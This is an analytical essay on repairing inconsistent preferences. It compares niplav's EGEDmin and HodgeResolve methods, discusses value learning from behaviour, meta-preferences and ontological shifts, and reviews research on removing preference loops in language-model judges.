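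niplav argues that HodgeResolve leaves a consistent ordering unchanged because the scores reproduce it exactly, with a distance of zero. The conclusion is right, but the reason is wrong. Take the ranking a, b, c, with a strength of 1 on all three arrows. The scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so a is 2/3 above b and 4/3 above c, which leaves an error of 1/3 on every arrow. The fit can't be perfect because the strengths don't add up. If a beats b by 1 and b beats c by 1, a should beat c by 2. Jiang and colleagues point out that when all strengths are equal, even a consistent triple has a mismatch of 1 around the triangle, compared with 3 for a loop.

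With one arrow between every two of the n options, each option's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by n. In a consistent ordering, the option in place k beats n − k others and loses to k − 1, so its score is (n + 1 − 2k)/n. Each place down lowers the score by 2/n, so sorting by score returns the original order.

In the seven-option example, where EGEDmin finds 49 turnings, HodgeResolve ranks option a first and option d last, with the five options in the loop tied between them. A tie is a reasonable summary of preferences that run in a circle, but it also means that HodgeResolve returns complete indifference for the academic's three contracts, which is the kind of repair niplav wanted to avoid.

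A single result can also suggest preferences the agent never expressed. If the agent's only preference among three options is for a over b, HodgeResolve scores a at 1/2, b at −1/2 and c at 0, which places c between the other two. EGEDmin instead gives three turnings, one for each possible position of c.

HodgeResolve does have one advantage in handling such gaps, because it can distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. If the agent is indifferent between a and c, the arrows in both directions pull their scores together, and both options end up above b. EGEDmin returns the same three turnings whether a and c are incomparable or equally good.

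niplav also compared how well the two methods preserve consistent parts. The averages are:

| Options | EGEDmin | HodgeResolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.932 |
| 6 (samples) | 0.950 | 0.879 |
| 7 (samples) | 0.932 | 0.831 |

The samples for seven options contain 1,580 graphs for EGEDmin and 65,536 for HodgeResolve. But EGEDmin is already ahead at five options, where the figures cover every possible graph. HodgeResolve's average continues to fall in larger samples, reaching 0.701 at ten options.

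These figures also favor HodgeResolve because niplav counts a preference as preserved if the two options end up tied. This explains HodgeResolve's perfect result for three options. When it makes the academic indifferent between all her contracts, all three of her original preferences count as preserved, while each of EGEDmin's turnings keeps two and reverses the third. niplav mentions a stricter definition that excludes ties but doesn't use it.

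EGEDmin also guarantees that if the agent strictly prefers every option in a group to every option outside it, the group stays ranked above the rest. niplav conjectured that HodgeResolve does the same, after checking every graph with up to five options and random samples of graphs with up to 13. The samples are weak evidence because few random graphs contain such a group, only about one in 650,000 with 13 options.

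The conjecture is false. Suppose an agent has ten options, of which four are excellent, four are decent, one is mediocre and one is bad. The agent prefers each excellent option to each decent one, each decent option to the mediocre one, and all nine to the bad one. It makes no other comparisons. HodgeRank's scores are 0.66 for each excellent option, −0.20 for each decent one, −0.94 for the mediocre one and −0.90 for the bad one. HodgeResolve therefore ranks the bad option above the mediocre one, although the agent strictly prefers the mediocre one and its preferences contain no loop.

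We can check the scores by confirming that the leftovers balance at every option. Each of the four arrows into the mediocre option has a leftover of 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, and these add up to 1.04. The only arrow out of it, to the bad option, has a leftover of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. The leftovers balance at the other options too. The mediocre option scores so low because it loses to four options that are themselves well below the excellent ones, and it has only one win. Adding the implied preferences for the excellent options over the mediocre one would put it back above the bad one. EGEDmin ranks it above the bad one without these additions, because it never deletes an arrow from a graph without loops.

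## Learning human values, changing concepts, and readers' objections

The 2022 essay devotes one sentence to teaching an AI human values. niplav proposes teaching an AI what people value, checking whether known human inconsistencies appear in what it learned, and then making the result consistent. He doesn't explain how the AI would learn these values.

The check is meant to catch learning at the wrong level of detail. For example, many people make the Allais choices, so an AI whose model of human preferences doesn't include them has probably missed something, perhaps because it described the options so finely that any behaviour counts as consistent. But the check only works if the AI stores preferences in a form that can represent the inconsistencies. Weighted arrows can't represent the Allais pattern, so an AI that used them would fail the check however well it had learned.

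In the successor essay, niplav gives the example of an AI assistant to a gambling addict. The assistant notices that the person's preferences run in a circle, and that they predictably lose money at the casino even though they otherwise care about money. niplav doesn't list the options, so suppose there are three. The person prefers a small bet to keeping the money, a large bet to a small one, and keeping the money to a large bet. There are three turnings:

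| Preference dropped | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Small bet over keeping the money | Keep the money, large bet, small bet |
| Large bet over small bet | Small bet, keep the money, large bet |
| Keeping the money over large bet | Large bet, small bet, keep the money |

Someone with the first ranking doesn't gamble, someone with the second gambles in moderation, and someone with the third bets as much as possible. All three are equally close to the original preferences, so the edit distance gives the assistant no reason to avoid the ranking that feeds the addiction.

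### Inferring preferences from behaviour

The learning step has a more basic problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases. An AI observes only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

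For the gambler, this allows some strange explanations. Perhaps the gambler is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, including losing. Perhaps they want nothing and act out of habit. Or perhaps they want the opposite of what a sensible observer would conclude, and are systematically wrong about how to get it. All three fit the behaviour perfectly. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

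Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One can build the "perfectly rational" and "wants nothing" explanations directly from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation needs more code to separate the person's wants from their biases. The opposite explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as simple. To choose between these explanations, the AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wants or biases that observation can't supply.

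niplav's check is an assumption of this kind, because someone has to decide beforehand which human behaviour counts as inconsistent. It rejects the gambler who is perfectly rational and the one who wants nothing, since neither has inconsistent preferences. It doesn't necessarily reject the opposite explanation. If we reverse every arrow in a preference graph, each loop is still a loop, and the turnings are the original ones upside down. An AI that only looked for loops could therefore pass the check and then rank everything backwards.

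The check can also reject a good explanation. If the AI concludes that the gambler consistently wants to keep their money but has a compulsion to bet, the inconsistency is in the planner, and the preferences need no repair. A check that looks for loops only in the preferences would count this as a failure to learn.

Inference can still work when the assumptions are right. niplav cites Evans and colleagues (2016), who inferred the preferences of simulated agents that had false beliefs or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Their estimates were similar to those made by people. But they specified in advance which kinds of bias to look for, and they didn't try to make the inferred preferences consistent.

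### What readers objected to

The 2022 essay received 23 points and five comments on LessWrong, and three of the comments were about typos. The successor essay received brief praise, and one reader suggested approaching lotteries by starting with incoherent behaviour and restricting it until it was "just barely well-behaved", for instance by requiring continuity or limiting computation.

The main objection came from a commenter on the 2022 essay, who thought that people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) should eventually have some influence on the repair, and that one shouldn't resolve conflicts "solely in the simplest way". Someone suggested in reply that meta-preferences could be included through logical constraints on which edits are allowed, or by giving different edits different weights.

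Giving all removals the same higher weight, as in the reply's example, would leave the turnings unchanged, but changing the weights of particular arrows can change them. If the gambler wishes they didn't want the small bet, we can give deleting that preference a weight of 0.5 and every other edit a weight of 1. The repair that ranks keeping the money first then has a total weight of 1.5, while the other two still have 2. Requiring that keeping the money rank above both bets gives the same result. Someone who wants to gamble in moderation could give a lower weight to deleting the preference for large bets over small ones.

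The reply answers the objection mathematically, but an AI still needs a way to determine the weights. If it infers them from behaviour, it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because a stated wish to quit could be a considered judgement or passing shame. Meta-preferences can also conflict. If they are constraints that form a loop, no ranking satisfies them all. Weights always give an answer, but may produce another tie.

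Even consistent meta-preferences might be a poor guide. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *a theory of human values*, one commenter criticised a scheme that uses each person's own meta-preferences to settle their final preferences, fearing that it would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy well. The same concern applies to niplav's method if an AI repairs someone's preferences once and then acts on the result indefinitely.

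Some people may also want to keep their preferences incomplete. niplav's method can't allow this, whatever weights or constraints are added, as long as it must return a complete ranking. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that incomplete preferences needn't lead to losses. Suppose Mira can't compare marbles with matchsticks. She might swap a bag of marbles for a box of matchsticks, then swap the box for the same bag with one marble missing. Thornley proposes a rule that would prevent this loss without making her rank the two, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. niplav's method would have to rank the matchsticks above or below each bag, and an AI shopping for her might never buy marbles again.

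An AI could also ask the person how to resolve an inconsistency. The 2022 essay partly allows for this, since it suggests telling an agent about its inconsistencies and the best ways to resolve them. Asking before choosing a repair would instead use the method to find good questions. In the seven-option example, learning which of the five arrows in the loop to drop would reduce the 49 turnings to between 4 and 29. In the gambler example, one answer would be enough to determine the repair.

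But that answer might depend on when the assistant asks. The gambler may choose differently at the casino than at home the next morning. If developers have already trained a system on someone's earlier judgements, a later correction doesn't undo that training. Asking seems best suited to an assistant that can wait for an answer before acting, and for such an assistant it's hard to see why repairing the preferences without asking would be better.

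### When the concepts change

A person's preferences can become inconsistent even if they never change their mind about what they want. People state their preferences in terms of a model of the world, and an ontological shift occurs when the model changes but the preferences are still stated in the old concepts. In the 2023 revision, niplav imagines an AI built to make diamonds, with a utility function that counts carbon atoms. If the AI adopts a physical theory in which atoms are no longer basic objects, the function may have nothing left to count. Value learning has the same problem when an AI learns values in human concepts but plans using its own concepts.

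niplav's small example has an agent that knows only two possible worlds, one with a fruit and one with nothing, and prefers the fruit. It then discovers that "fruit" covers both apples and tomatoes. Apples are more typical fruit, so niplav assigns a coefficient of 0.8 to apple and 0.2 to tomato. Both inherit the old preference over nothing, but the agent has no preference between them.

Counting edits leaves them tied. One turning is apple, tomato, nothing, and the other is tomato, apple, nothing, each a single added arrow away.

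The successor essay's method for ontological shifts uses weighted arrows instead. niplav calculates the strength of each new preference by multiplying the strength of the old one by the coefficients of the two new options. If the agent preferred fruit to nothing by 1, and "nothing" keeps a coefficient of 1, it now prefers an apple to nothing by 0.8 and a tomato to nothing by 0.2. These preferences form no loop, so HodgeRank reproduces their strengths exactly and ranks apple above tomato by 0.6.

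That calculation applies niplav's later rule to his earlier example, and its result is a problem because the agent never preferred apples to tomatoes. The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from how typical each is of the old concept, and a typical fruit isn't necessarily a better one. The rule also makes values depend on how finely the agent divides its concepts. If "fruit" splits into ten equally typical kinds, each with a coefficient of 0.1, the agent prefers each kind to nothing by only 0.1, a tenth of its original preference for fruit. Counting edits gives a tie, which seems more faithful to what the agent wanted.

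niplav proves that when an agent goes through several shifts, applying HodgeRank after each one can give a different result from applying it once at the end. The fruit example shows this if we add a second shift, in which the agent learns that an empty world is impossible and drops "nothing" from its options. An agent that applied HodgeRank after the first shift still prefers apple to tomato by 0.6. If it waited, it loses both inherited preferences along with "nothing", and apple and tomato are tied. Two agents with the same original values and the same discoveries can therefore end up with different preferences because one applied HodgeRank earlier. niplav conjectures that some other method avoids this.

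His approach also requires a list of coefficients that specify which new options correspond to each old one, and to what degree. He contrasts it with a method by de Blanc (2011) that needs no such list and instead tries to work out the correspondence by matching how states lead to one another in the old and new models. De Blanc notes that this method is impractical for large models.

### Loops in the judgements of AI models

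Developers often use a language model as a judge, having it compare answers in pairs to rank or train other models. The judge's preferences sometimes form loops. Several teams have used preference graphs to address this, and their results give some idea of what removing loops achieves in practice.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PGED, a method that combines the preferences of several small judges. It adds up their preferences in one weighted graph, deletes arrows with a low total weight until no loop is left, and ranks each answer by how many others can be reached from it. An earlier version, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), reports that GPT-4o's preferences among ten answers to each problem contained a loop for 64% of the programming problems and 38%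 of the mathematics problems.

The team then used PGED to choose the best of ten answers on five benchmarks. Removing loops raised the average score by only one or two points, from 54.87 to 56.05 with three small judges combined and from 53.07 to 55.02 with a single much larger judge.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ELSPR, a method for cleaning the data used to train a judge. They rank the answers in each set of overlapping loops by number of wins and discard the judgements that don't fit the ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data. Training on the cleaned data instead of all the data reduced the share of test answers in loops from 64.3% to 50.5%, whereas discarding a random fifth of the data had little effect. Agreement with human judgements improved much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

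Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, remove loops during training. A judge compares every pair among a group of answers, a fast approximate method deletes the arrows that conflict with an overall ranking, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. With four answers per question, they found loops in 5% to 9% of cases. GPT-4o's 64% isn't directly comparable because it came from sets of ten answers, which offer far more opportunities for a loop. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chatbot ability, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.9, compared with 52.0 when they computed rewards with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each score has a margin of error of 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

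PGED's theoretical guarantee assumes that there is a true set of preferences without loops and that each judge gets any given comparison wrong less than half the time. Liu and colleagues likewise treat loops mainly as random errors. The published version of *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has some evidence that discarding judgements involved in loops does little harm. Human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded comparisons, against 52.6% of those kept. The model agreed with humans on 51.2% of the discarded comparisons and 80.6% of the rest. Many of the discarded comparisons were probably close calls, and a judge of chatbot answers can do without them.

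An AI learning human values may need to learn about people's disagreements. Suppose three people rank three policies as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties, reward scores can match majority preferences only if there is no such loop. Deleting an arrow from this loop overrules a two-thirds majority without correcting anyone's mistake. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) measures the problem more carefully, giving a loop less weight when its weakest comparison is close to an even split. This at least distinguishes loops that might come from a few stray votes from loops backed by solid majorities.

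A single person's loops needn't be noise either. The post *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives procrastination as an example of irrationality that doesn't easily fit a model of true preferences plus noise. The gambler's loop is similar, since it may come back every payday. Asking the same question several times can help, because random errors tend to average out. But a loop that persists when the question is repeated could reflect either a stable bias or something the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that watching the person for longer won't settle which.
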